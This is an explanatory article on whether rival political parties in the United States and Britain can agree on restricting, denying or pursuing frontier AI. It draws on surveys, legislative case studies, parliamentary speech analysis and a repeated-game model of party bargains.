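# Cross-party consensus on restricting or pursuing frontier AI

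## What counts as consensus between parties

Cross-party consensus is agreement on a policy between political parties that compete to govern the same state. Americans usually call it bipartisan, because Democrats and Republicans hold nearly every seat in Congress. Rival parties have sometimes agreed to limit or develop a dangerous technology, and some of these agreements outlasted the governments that made them. Older examples concern embryo research, nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

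Since about 2023 the same question has arisen for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models. Much of the case for restricting them rests on two prospects. One is superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability across most intellectual work. The other is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable AI systems with little human involvement. Legislators' definitions of superintelligence vary. The ban that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 would also cover systems that only match human cognitive performance, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The case for pursuing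 frontier AI rests on economic growth, medicine and science, and the fear that another state, above all China, will develop it first.

Elite consensus decides policy. It is agreement among those who can enact or undo a measure, in practice party leaders, legislators and senior officials. The consensus is cross-party when leading members of rival parties support the measure. Support from only a few dissenters in each party is not enough.

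Scholars of British politics have long disputed how much agreement the word "consensus" implies. Between 1945 and the mid-1970s, both Labour and Conservative governments kept the welfare state, a mixture of public and private industry, and a commitment to full employment. Critics of the idea of a "post-war consensus" replied that this continuity proved little about agreement, because the parties' ideologies remained opposed throughout, with Labour wanting a more equal society and the Conservatives wanting to preserve certain inequalities. *Reassessing Britain's 'Post-War Consensus'* describes the resulting stalemate. To resolve it, Heffernan (2002), in *'The Possible as the Art of Politics'*, proposed treating consensus as a framework that limits what senior politicians think feasible, within which they still disagree. He denies that it is ever an agreement that parties freely enter.

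Both sides of that dispute are useful for AI policy. Parties can agree on a measure for different reasons. One may support rules on frontier models because it fears that humans will lose control of them, while the other supports the rules because it distrusts large technology companies. Elite consensus, as used here, requires only that they agree on the measure. But on Heffernan's account, a party may keep a policy only because it sees no workable alternative, and that acceptance can end when the dominant ideas change, as it did in Britain when free-market economics displaced the post-war model.

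### Four things that resemble consensus

Majority support in polls is especially easy to mistake for consensus between parties. After the congressional elections of November 2026, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours who wants AI development to slow down, noted that four in five Americans favoured keeping AI safety rules even if that meant slower progress, and that government policy was far from what voters said they wanted. But poll respondents do not schedule or draft bills, and supporting "safety rules" does not settle whether to require audits, require licences or impose a ban. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, yet Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it unclear what form any action in Congress would take.

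A bill with a sponsor from each party shows only that two legislators agree, though political scientists do use sponsorship to measure cooperation. Dobson and Lollis (2026), in *Congressional Bipartisanship Scores by Member and Issue Area, 1983–2024*, collected more than 2.4 million cosponsorship decisions by members of Congress and built their scores from those made on the day a bill was introduced. Their "attract" score is the share of a legislator's first-day cosponsors who came from the other party, averaged over all the legislator's bills. Their "offer" score is the share of a legislator's own first-day cosponsorships that went to the other party's bills. Both scores count a newcomer's cosponsorship as much as a party leader's.

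In the House of Representatives, the leaders of the majority largely decide which bills come to a vote. Laurel Harbridge, in *Is Bipartisanship Dead?*, found that House members kept cosponsoring bills across party lines from the 1970s into the 2000s while their leaders turned to bills that divided the parties. In Good Authority's *Congress is more bipartisan than you think* (2015), she counts a bill as bipartisan if at least a fifth of its cosponsors come from the party opposite the sponsor's. By that measure, bipartisan cosponsorship declined by less than 20 percent between 1973 and 2006. Among cosponsored bills that reached a recorded vote, the bipartisan share fell much further, from 84 percent in the 1973–74 Congress to 51 percent in the 1995–96 Congress.

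The AI bills of 2026 ran into the same obstacle. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that the leaders of both parties had responded indifferently to cross-party proposals. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that eleven bills from one such package cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September.

Lopsided votes are better evidence because they happen only if leaders allow them, but they show agreement only on the matter voted on. On November 9, 2026 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits and the electricity costs of data centres, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The vote did not settle how a company may train or release a model. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective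 list that ran to early August, includes only one enacted law, the similarly narrow TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with sexual images published without the subject's consent. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported 53 state bills in 2025 on such images and on child sexual abuse material. Wiblin expects that 70 or more senators might also vote for some measures on frontier AI, such as making companies protect their models from Chinese theft, but he sees no comparable majority for the slowdown he considers necessary.

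Silence is the hardest to tell from agreement, because a leader who has never considered a question won't disagree with anyone about it. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times's judgement that AI seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he became British prime minister in July 2026. About four months later, after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from government AI experts, he promised to take personal charge of Britain's defence against AI risks. It would have been a mistake to interpret his silence that summer as contentment with existing policy.

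### Restricting, denying, pursuing

The phrase "bipartisan agreement on AI" is unclear unless it specifies what the parties agree to do. They may agree to restrict frontier AI at home, through rules on what domestic companies may train or release. They may agree to deny it to a rival state, mainly through export controls that ban foreign sales of advanced AI chips or require a licence for them. Or they may agree to pursue it faster, by funding research and speeding up permits for data centres.

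The parties can agree on any one of these without agreeing on the others. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, rejected a moratorium on AI development because America would "lose our edge to China", while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted Congress to act immediately to slow things down. They had still not resolved this dispute two months later, when members of both parties were pressing for tighter controls on chip sales to China, as Lau and colleagues describe.

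A single politician can also want all three at once, because the policies affect different people. A senator could vote to require outside audits of AI developers, stop chip makers selling to China, and give universities more money for AI research without contradiction. Politicians already combine two of the aims in public. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put federal research funding and safety rules for the largest models into one draft law. Burnham has set up a cabinet committee to "unlock the opportunities" of AI while managing it safely, and wants an international agreement on keeping humans in control, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He names no rival state in his four proposed guardrails, but he could support export controls without contradicting them.

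The aims of restricting and pursuing frontier AI conflict in some measures. A moratorium, for example, slows the pursuit of AI by restricting domestic companies, which is why Johnson objects to it. In other measures, the two aims support each other. Wiblin, who favours restriction, argues for export controls partly because they would strengthen the American position if the United States ever sought an AI treaty with China.

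### Breadth, depth and durability

A solid consensus differs from a loose one in breadth, depth and durability. Breadth is whether the party leaderships agree. Depth is whether they agree on a binding instrument, such as a statute with penalties, or only on an aim. Durability is whether the opposition keeps the policy once in power.

Agreement on restricting frontier AI lacked breadth in the United States in September 2026, only partly because of the split between Johnson and Jeffries. Neither party had united behind a plan, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), so the two could hardly share one. President Donald Trump was calling the danger a "hoax" while John Thune, the Republican Senate leader, was drafting an AI bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The breadth of agreement in Britain is harder to judge, and will remain uncertain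 until a government publishes a bill. In July 2026 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, warned that AI firms "won't come here" if Britain overregulates (Koopman, *Kemi Badenoch*, 2026). Her warning is in tension with Burnham's later call for guardrails, though the two could still agree on a modest law.

British policy has been weakest on depth. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Hansen, in *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, a critical piece in the left-wing magazine Chartist, says that the government soon abandoned the pledge for something much weaker. According to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, by October 2026 ministers wanted Britain to lead the world on AI rules but were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. Ministers from one party can share an aim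 and still fail to settle on an instrument, because they also have to decide who pays for it, who enforces it and which companies it binds. Two rival parties will find it harder to agree on these details.

Observers can check the breadth and depth of a consensus at any time from speeches, votes and the text of bills. They can check its durability only after a new party or coalition takes power. An opposition party gives up nothing when it promises to keep a policy, and it cannot yet act on a threat to undo one. Once in office, it can undo the policy, so leaving it in place counts as a choice.

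A policy that survives only a partial change of power is weaker evidence of consensus. When Burnham became leader in 2026, the governing party and its members of Parliament stayed the same. The Congress that convenes on January 3, 2027 will have new Democratic majorities, but the same Republican president will be in office. Either change may alter AI policy considerably, but neither gives an opposition party full control over its rivals' policies.

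A policy is durable if its substance lasts, even under a new name. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The new name alone doesn't show whether the policy lasted. That would require comparing the institute's powers, funding and work before and after the change.

A policy's survival can also be misleading evidence of consensus. The policy may last because incoming ministers have more urgent business and never review it, and the first minister who takes an interest then ends it. Survival is evidence of consensus only if something forced the new government to decide, such as a budget, an expiry date, or a company lobbying for repeal, and it chose to keep the policy. Dobson and Lollis cite earlier research in which legislators who work across party lines produced more durable laws. That fits the idea that consensus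 protects policy, although such legislators may also choose less contentious subjects.

### From agreement to law

How much agreement a law needs depends on the country's constitution. The British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, so it can pass a bill against every opposition vote if its own members stay united. The House of Lords can delay most bills but cannot block them permanently. A British government with a majority therefore doesn't need cross-party consensus to enact a law on frontier AI or to repeal one that an earlier government passed.

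Passing most bills is harder in the United States. A simple majority is enough in the House, and in the Senate it is enough to confirm nominees and pass budget measures. But most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to vote to end debate before a final vote. Blocking a bill by withholding those votes is called a filibuster, and senators can do it without speaking continuously (Greene, 2026, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*). Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, so they will need at least four Republican votes to end debate, even if all their own members vote together. A simple majority could also change the 60-vote practice, but Democratic senators disagree about whether to do so.

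Overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The Constitution sets that threshold, so filibuster reform would not lower it. With 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, united Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House. WHYY's *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep* reported that Trump threatened after the election to veto the Democrats' agenda. Wiblin thinks an override on strong AI rules would be very hard at the current level of concern. He sees more room in bills that fund the government or the military, which a president would find very hard to veto.

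These thresholds also affect how strongly a law's survival indicates consensus. Repealing an ordinary American statute again takes 60 votes in the Senate, and two-thirds of both houses if the president vetoes the repeal. An AI law could thus remain in force long after one party had turned against it, because 41 senators still defended it. Britain's Parliament can repeal a law by simple majority, so when a new government has the votes to repeal its predecessor's policy and faces real pressure to do so, but declines, consensus is a much more likely explanation than it would be in the United States.

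## How parties take sides on a new technology

For several years most parties had no position on AI, so they could not break with a consensus on it. New issues tend to divide parties in steps, and at first nobody has settled what the problem is. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) describes American AI policy between 2019 and 2022 this way. A state legislator could treat AI as a matter of jobs, privacy, policing or competition with China, and each view suggested a different law. Lobbies had not formed stable sides and party leaders had given no clear signal, so legislators facing an AI bill had little to go on except the sponsor's argument and the witnesses' testimony.

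Next, politicians connect the new issue to subjects they already argue about. Voters habitually trust one party more than another on certain subjects, which political scientists call issue ownership, and a party gains by linking new questions to the subjects it owns. For example, a bill on software that sets insurance prices changes from a technology bill to a civil rights bill when legislators move from debating how the software works to debating whether Black customers pay more.

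Leaders then give party cues, signals that show members and voters which position is their party's. A legislator with no firm view on AI can follow the president or the party leadership, and voting the other way becomes politically risky.

Voters are usually the last to take sides. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that most people form a view on an unfamiliar policy by picking up arguments from politicians and commentators rather than by reasoning it through themselves. They resist arguments they recognise as coming from the other side, and answer a pollster with whatever comes to mind. When the leaders of both parties agree, the people who follow politics most closely are the most likely to support the shared position, whichever party they prefer. Once the leaders split, these people split too, while many others have yet to notice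 the disagreement. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites later research that similarly finds that, on issues that divide the parties, people tend to adopt the view of their own side's politicians and give less weight to the arguments themselves.

### Bail, hiring and insurance in the American states

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff looked for the start of this process in state legislatures, which were passing AI laws while Congress did little. They combined a survey with case studies of enacted laws. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states responded, a response rate of about 2 percent. No one from California or Texas took part. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators.

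On broad questions the parties barely differed. Sixty-five percent of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant gap between the parties, and 96 percent supported careful management of AI. The differences appeared when the questions turned to government power and to particular uses:

| Position in the survey by Jacobson and colleagues | Democrats | Republicans |
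|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Supports legislation on data privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Prefers formal regulation by government | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: automation of work | 30% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: police use | 51% | 18% |
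| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

Only 8 percent of Republicans surveyed chose self-regulation by industry, while 53 percent wanted governments to monitor AI and offer incentives without formal rules. But support for building the government's own AI expertise was about 31 percentage points lower among Republicans than among Democrats. When asked whom policymakers should listen to, Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did. The two parties were closest on academics, whom both ranked second out of seven groups on ethical and social questions.

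The sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. The 29-point gap on formal regulation is too large to be explained by chance, but a sample this small could easily miss a real gap of 10 points. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that the parties disagreed about policy tools than that they agreed about urgency. The legislators answered before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought AI to general attention.

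Jacobson and colleagues use case studies to examine four triggers that can make a new issue partisan: how politicians define the problem, which policy tool they propose, which stakeholders take part, and which existing policy field they place the issue in.

A bill in Idaho almost failed because of how it defined the problem. In 2019 the state became the first to legislate on the software that courts use to assess the risk of releasing defendants before trial. The original bill required proof that these tools were free of bias, and it only narrowly left committee. Opponents denied that the tools had a racial bias problem, and a witness for the state's defence lawyers argued that the existing bail system was the real source of unfairness. The bill's Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then dropped the proof of bias requirement and kept a rule that let the public inspect all documents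 about the tools, with no exception for trade secrets. The new version avoided the older dispute over racial bias and focused on transparency, which neither party had claimed as its own issue. The Republican-dominated legislature passed it unanimously.

A 2019 Illinois law, passed with support from both parties, required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, an amendment added a different policy tool, a reporting requirement. Employers who relied solely on AI to select people for in-person interviews had to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. The amendment had no enforcement mechanism, and a Republican representative defended it as a minimal burden, but a small bloc of Republicans in each chamber voted against it. Because the amendment also brought racial bias into the debate, they may have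 objected to more than the reporting requirement.

Colorado passed two laws a year apart that drew different witnesses and different levels of Republican support. The first, in 2021, required insurers to test their pricing systems for discrimination and report the results, and it passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for radical changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academic testified. The 2022 law was arguably tougher, since it temporarily stopped police and public schools from acquiring new facial recognition systems, but some of the Republicans who had argued against the insurance bill supported it. Six academics also supported it, and the only two opposing witnesses came from a security industry association and Clearview AI, which sells such systems.

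Colorado's facial recognition law also illustrates what Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". A policy subsystem is a field such as criminal justice or education, with its own regular lobbyists, experts and arguments. AI had no field of its own, so a sponsor could place a bill in the field where the politics were most favourable. By covering schools as well as police, the Colorado bill avoided becoming another fight about policing. Chaney similarly presented his Idaho bill as a rule about government use of technology. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union helped him by describing a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. This interested legislators who had opposed the bill.

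Business interests can give Republican legislators a reason to support regulation rather than oppose it. The American Bail Coalition, a trade body for bail insurers, was central to drafting the Idaho bill. Its members depend on defendants who need to post bail, and risk assessment software threatened that business. Established industries like this one often have better lobbyists than the AI companies that might displace them.

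Some of this agreement was weaker than the votes suggest. Republicans may have accepted a notice rule because it cost employers little and implied that hiring with AI was acceptable, while Democrats may have accepted it as a first step toward stricter rules. Jacobson and colleagues call the result a "pseudo-consensus". It is fragile because the stricter rules Democrats would seek next are what Republicans were trying to avoid.

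They give several reasons why agreement then became harder. Politicians tied AI to subjects already associated with their parties. AI developers, who had been isolated and poorly organised in Colorado, learned to coordinate their lobbying. Legislatures that had passed notice and transparency rules moved on to stronger measures. These explanations are plausible, but the survey and the case studies both stop in 2022, so they are better evidence of what made agreement possible than of what ended it. The case studies also cover only bills that passed, though a bill that failed because the parties disagreed would have been at least as informative.

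Voting records suggest that the parties were already moving apart on AI before 2022. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 1,700 individual votes from 32 roll calls on state AI bills between 2019 and 2022. Early AI votes split the parties relatively little, but by the last year the average AI vote was more partisan than the average vote overall, though 32 roll calls are a small sample for identifying a trend. Democrats and liberals were more likely to support bills that protected consumers from AI, while neither party nor ideology clearly predicted votes on bills that promoted economic development.

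None of these laws governed the training of frontier models. Losing control of a superintelligent system is a new kind of problem that neither party was associated with, and judging by the evidence from Idaho, that should make agreement easier. But the remedies advocates propose, such as compulsory audits or licences, are formal regulation, which most Republican legislators in the survey did not want. A sponsor who persuaded both parties that the danger was real would still have to get them to agree on how to address it.

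### Governing parties and opposition parties

Being in office also seems to affect how a party talks about AI. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) draws on 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, including the British and American legislatures but not South Korea's. Keyword searches in many languages found 19,411 speeches that might concern AI, and a language model identified 5,317 that connected it to work. Without being given the speaker's party, the model classified whether each speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity and what response the speaker proposed. On 538 speeches that a researcher also coded, the model agreed with the researcher on relevance 97.8 percent of the time and was somewhat less accurate on threats, opportunities and responses.

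Of the responses to AI that politicians mentioned, 55.2 percent involved enablement and investment, such as support for firms, infrastructure and public-sector adoption. Regulation and restriction accounted for 21.8 percent and training for 20.6 percent. Only 2.3 percent involved compensation for workers who lose out, though earlier research on automation had led scholars to expect it.

Party families spoke about AI and work at similar rates but differed greatly in what they said. Among speeches with a clear diagnosis of AI's effect on work, about nine in ten from the radical left described it as a threat. Conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties mentioned opportunity in roughly 80 to 86 percent of theirs and threat in only about a third, with some speeches mentioning both. Social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity about equally, but on balance preferred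 enabling AI to restricting it. Greens saw more threat than opportunity and split evenly between regulating AI and enabling it.

The radical right's speeches closely resembled those of the mainstream right, which emphasized national competitiveness and the danger of falling behind. This is surprising because other research links exposure to automation with support for radical right parties, so they could have campaigned against AI on behalf of threatened workers. A party's existing vocabulary seems to have influenced its position more than the interests of some of its voters did.

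The most useful comparison for a policy that has to survive a change of government is between parties in and out of office. After adjusting for party family, country and year, Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were more likely to describe AI as an opportunity and to favour enabling it, while opposition parties leaned toward describing it as a threat and favouring regulation. They chart the size of this gap but describe it in the text only as "somewhat" more likely, without a percentage. It is clearly smaller than the gap between party families, since the radical left and the parties of the right are nearly 60 points apart in how often they mention threat.

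Ministers answer for economic growth and for modernising public services, which gives them an incentive to present AI as useful and manageable. This could explain why governing parties are more positive about AI than opposition parties, but Chueri and Törnberg claim only an association. Their analysis does not isolate the effect of a party moving from opposition into government, and the parties that win office may have been friendlier to AI all along.

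If being in office does cause part of the difference, a party that demanded strict rules in opposition will probably want looser ones once it governs, and the party it defeated may start to want stricter ones. The two could swap positions at every election without ever agreeing. A consensus on restricting AI would then be more vulnerable to a change of government than a consensus on pursuing it, because governing would push every party toward pursuit. A governing party's support for restriction would also be better evidence of commitment than an opposition party's. Labour's retreat from its 2024 manifesto pledge of binding regulation is consistent with this effect of office, but a single case cannot establish it.

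The study covers AI and work, and its results may not carry over to catastrophic risk. Even within the speeches on regulation, the largest topic, at 36.1 percent, was copyright and the protection of creative industries and the media. Ministers might become more cautious about catastrophic risk after taking office, since they see intelligence that opposition politicians do not and would take the blame for a disaster, but parliamentary speeches about jobs are not enough to show whether they do.

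### What officials and members of Congress say

American local officials became much more supportive of AI regulation after ChatGPT appeared. Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022, and a different sample of 504 in May and June 2023. The share who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent. It rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats, so the gap between the parties halved from 32 points to 16. The narrowing of the gap is less certain than the overall rise, because the difference between the two parties' increases was not statistically significant.

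Republican and Democratic officials held similar views on most of AI's likely effects. Across both surveys, 83 percent of officials expected more surveillance and 69 percent expected more misinformation. Party made a bigger difference to which remedies they favoured. Democrats more strongly supported rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair, although 72 percent of all officials supported such rules. The parties did not differ significantly on stricter data privacy rules, as was also the case in the survey of state legislators.

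In 2024, a House task force with equal numbers from each party made joint recommendations on AI. By June 2026, NOTUS, a Washington news organisation, found the parties sharply divided. Its journalist Anusha Mathur used public statements and proposed bills to sort 256 senators and representatives, a little under half of Congress, into those who were critical of AI, positive about it or mixed. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans in this group were generally positive, and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were generally critical. In each party, fewer than 15 percent held the opposite view from the majority.

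Mathur calls her method inherently subjective, and members' reactions to it affected the result. She emailed every member to check the label she had given them. Ten agreed to interviews and 38 more sent statements. After Democratic offices objected, she reduced the number of Democrats in the critical group by twelve. She moved Dave Min of California, who had warned of "a revolution" if politicians failed to deal with the challenges of AI, to the mixed group. The database lists 134 Democrats, so the change lowered the share labeled critical by about nine percentage points. Only one Republican office asked for a different label, because it considered its member very positive. Republicans were happy to be identified with their party's position, while many Democrats leaned against AI but did not want to be known for it.

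The labels also mix attitudes to AI with views on other subjects. Mathur usually counted members as critical if they had sponsored a bill such as the GUARDRAILS Act, which would preserve state AI rules. She usually counted them as positive if they wanted deregulation to advance AI, such as faster permits for its infrastructure. A member could support both measures and have no opinion on how to control a superintelligent system. The database shows that the parties had taken sides on AI in general, but those general positions are a poor guide to how they would vote on a specific law for frontier models. It also omits members without enough of a public record, who may be the easiest to persuade.

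Politicians from both parties pointed to President Trump's influence. Rhode Island Democrat Seth Magaziner told NOTUS that Trump's hands-off approach had "really set things back in Congress". California Republican Vince Fong called him the strongest voice for American leadership in AI. A president has a strong influence on his party, but not every member follows his lead. Republican senator Josh Hawley had already drawn media attention for his forceful criticism of AI.

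### Why voters can agree while their representatives divide

Voters divide less along party lines than members of Congress do. NOTUS reports that most Republican and Democratic voters oppose AI data centres in their own areas. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025, including about 2,000 each in the United States and Britain. People in every country strongly supported regulation, with little difference between left and right. Those who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive.

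Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which people chose between pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, gave authority to government or companies, and applied nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first, and left–right ideology made no difference to this preference. But the survey measured ideology, not party. The analysis also combined all seven countries, so a partisan gap in the United States alone could have disappeared in the average.

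Part of the contrast between voters and politicians arises because pollsters often ask about aims, while legislators have to vote on specific measures. The surveys of state and local officials found the same pattern within a single group, whose members agreed about the risks but disagreed about formal rules. Voters might divide too if pollsters asked them about licences, fines and a new federal agency. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because when Lundgren and Tallberg offered a choice between government authority and self-regulation by companies, ideology made no difference to the answers either.

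Under Zaller's theory, timing may explain some of the rest. Members of Congress hear constantly from the president, party leaders and lobbyists, while many voters have had no reason to learn their party's line on AI. The voters' agreement could be temporary, and would fade first among those who follow politics most closely. Some of them might instead push their leaders to change course, but the theory gives little reason to expect it.

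Representatives can also ignore their voters on AI as long as it doesn't decide many votes. A Republican voter who wants stricter AI rules may still vote Republican because of taxes or immigration, so a Republican representative who opposes those rules risks little. Campaign money from the AI industry gives some members another reason to take that risk. The risk grows once enough voters choose candidates based on AI policy.

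Party cues seem to have begun to reach the public. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats, including people who only lean toward each party, had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. In February 2026 the figures were 61 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats. This reversal followed the change from a Democratic to a Republican president, and the simplest explanation is that people trust the government more when their own party runs it. The reversal does not mean that Democrats have turned against regulation, since someone can want strict rules and doubt that Trump's administration will enforce them.

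The same surveys measured confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In 2024, 60 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats expressed little or no confidence. By 2026 that share had fallen to 53 percent among Republicans and risen to 65 percent among Democrats. Elections do not change who runs AI companies, so this gap needs another explanation, possibly the industry's closeness to the Trump administration. Brian Chen of Data & Society, a research institute, told NOTUS that technology companies had visibly attached themselves to the administration, which made them easy enemies for Democrats.

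Majorities in both parties still distrust the government and the companies, which leaves room for a law that voters in either party could accept. But if voters continue to trust the government more when their own party holds the presidency, a Democratic victory in 2028 would make Republican voters more suspicious of federal AI rules, including any written by a Republican administration. Republican politicians who wanted to repeal those rules would then find their voters more receptive.

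## Why rival parties keep or break a bargain

A party that comes to power can usually undo whatever it agreed to in opposition, because no court will enforce a promise between parties. Economists explain why parties sometimes keep these promises anyway by modeling politics as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly and can react to what the others did before. In such a model, a governing party keeps the bargain because it expects to lose office one day and wants its rival to keep it then.

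In 1957 Anthony Downs assumed that politicians care only about winning office. As *Macroeconomics and Politics* explains, two such parties follow the same policy when in office, so they have nothing to bargain over. The economist Alberto Alesina replied that parties care about policy too. A party may promise moderation to win votes, but nothing makes it keep the promise once it has won, and voters who realise this will ignore the promise. If there were only one election, the winner would follow the policy it preferred from the start.

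The prospect of later elections gives the winner a reason for restraint. Alesina's *Macroeconomic Policy in a Two-party System as a Repeated Game* considers two parties that disagree about inflation and unemployment. If each does as it likes in office, the economy fluctuates with the elections. The parties can reduce or eliminate these fluctuations by building reputations for restraint or by committing to a common rule. Alesina's *Credibility and Policy Convergence in a Two-Party System with Rational Voters* (1988) applies the same reasoning to party competition in general.

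### A worked example

In this example with illustrative numbers, two parties disagree about how tightly to restrict frontier AI. On a scale from 0 (no restriction) to 1 (a complete halt), one party's ideal is 0 and the other's is 1. In each term of office, a party loses the square of the distance between the policy and its ideal. It loses nothing when it gets its way, 1 when its rival does, and 1/4 when the policy is halfway between their ideals.

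The party now in office has probability p of winning each later election. It gives the next term a weight of δ (delta), which is always below 1, compared with the present term. If δ is 0.9, a loss next term matters 0.9 times as much as the same loss now, and a loss in the term after that matters 0.81 times as much. The parties have agreed on 1/2, and both know that if either breaks the agreement, every later winner will impose its own ideal.

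If the governing party keeps the compromise, it loses 1/4 in every term. With later terms weighted by δ, the total is (1/4)/(1−δ). If it breaks the compromise, it loses nothing this term, but in each later term it has a probability of 1−p of being out of office and losing 1. That total is δ(1−p)/(1−δ). The party does better by keeping the compromise when the first total is no larger than the second, which simplifies to:

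δ ≥ 1/(4(1−p))

The weaker party has to pass the same test when it holds office, with its own lower chance of winning in place of p.

| Stronger party's chance of winning each election | δ at which the stronger party keeps the halfway deal | δ at which the weaker party keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 or more | 0.5 or more |
| 0.6 | 0.625 or more | 0.42 or more |
| 0.75 or above | never | 0.33 or more at 0.75, less above it |

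If the two parties are equally likely to win each election, both keep the deal as long as they care at least half as much about the next term as about this one. A party with a 75 percent chance of winning every election never keeps it, however patient it is, because it would rather govern as it likes most of the time and put up with its rival's choices the rest of the time. The worst a rival can do on this scale is impose its own ideal whenever it governs, so fear of retaliation alone cannot sustain a deal that fails this test.

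A party that is strongly favoured to win elections won't keep a deal halfway between the two parties' positions, but it might still keep one closer to its own. Suppose the party that wants no restriction has a 75 percent chance of winning each election, and both parties have a δ of 0.9. Then both will keep any agreed level between about 0.18 and 0.47.

Dixit, Grossman and Gul (2000), in *The Dynamics of Political Compromise*, analysed bargains of this kind when the parties' strength keeps changing. In their model, two parties share a fixed pie in every period, and the party in power has the final say over how to divide it. Although the chance of gaining or losing strength depends only on the parties' current strength, the best bargain they can sustain also depends on their history. A governing party's share depends on its current strength and on whether it has been stronger since it last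 took power, so two governments with equal support today may receive different shares.

The example depends heavily on squaring the losses. If a party's loss is proportional to distance, its loss under the halfway policy is 1/2 every term. Its average loss from alternating between the two ideals at even odds is also 1/2, so it gains nothing from compromise. The governing party can still gain by breaking the deal now, so it will. With proportional losses, no compromise anywhere on the scale can last, whatever the odds, because each party's gain equals the other's loss.

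Parties bargain because they fear extreme policies more than they dislike moderate ones. A party that could accept audits but thinks a complete halt would be ruinous has losses that grow roughly with the square of a policy's distance from the one it prefers. So does a party that would tolerate slow development but thinks an unrestricted race would be catastrophic. Some advocates of a halt, however, think half-measures would not prevent humans from losing control of AI. They consider a moderate law nearly as bad as no restriction, so they have little reason to protect it.

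A wide gap between the parties does not by itself prevent a bargain. In the example, doubling the distance between the parties' ideal policies quadruples both the loss from compromise and the loss under the rival's rule, so the thresholds stay the same. *Political Economy Lecture 12* (Acemoglu, 2017) describes a related model in which greater disagreement can even help, by pushing one party to adopt the policy voters want.

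### If the question will not come up again

The formula applies when the parties face the same decision every term. But they may expect events to settle it for good, for instance if a company builds a system that no government can control or another state gains a permanent lead. Let q be the probability that the decision still matters next term. The weight the governing party gives the next term then falls from δ to δq. If δ is 0.9 and q is 0.5, δq is 0.45. That is below the 0.5 needed at even odds, so the bargain fails even though both parties are patient.

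The threshold is the same if the policy in force becomes permanent instead of irrelevant, because permanence increases a party's losses from keeping the deal and from breaking it by the same proportion.

Politicians act on their own belief about q, whether or not it is correct. A minister who thinks superintelligence is decades away can treat AI like energy or pensions, where today's opposition will get its turn to set policy. One who thinks the decisive choices will fall within the current term has little to fear from a rival who governs afterwards. Warnings that time is short may persuade both parties to act, but they also weaken this reason for keeping a bargain.

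### Repealing a ban and unbuilding a machine

The two parties risk different things. A new government can repeal a restriction and let companies start building again, though the companies will have lost time. But once companies have built a dangerous capability and others know how to reproduce it, a new government cannot remove it by passing a law.

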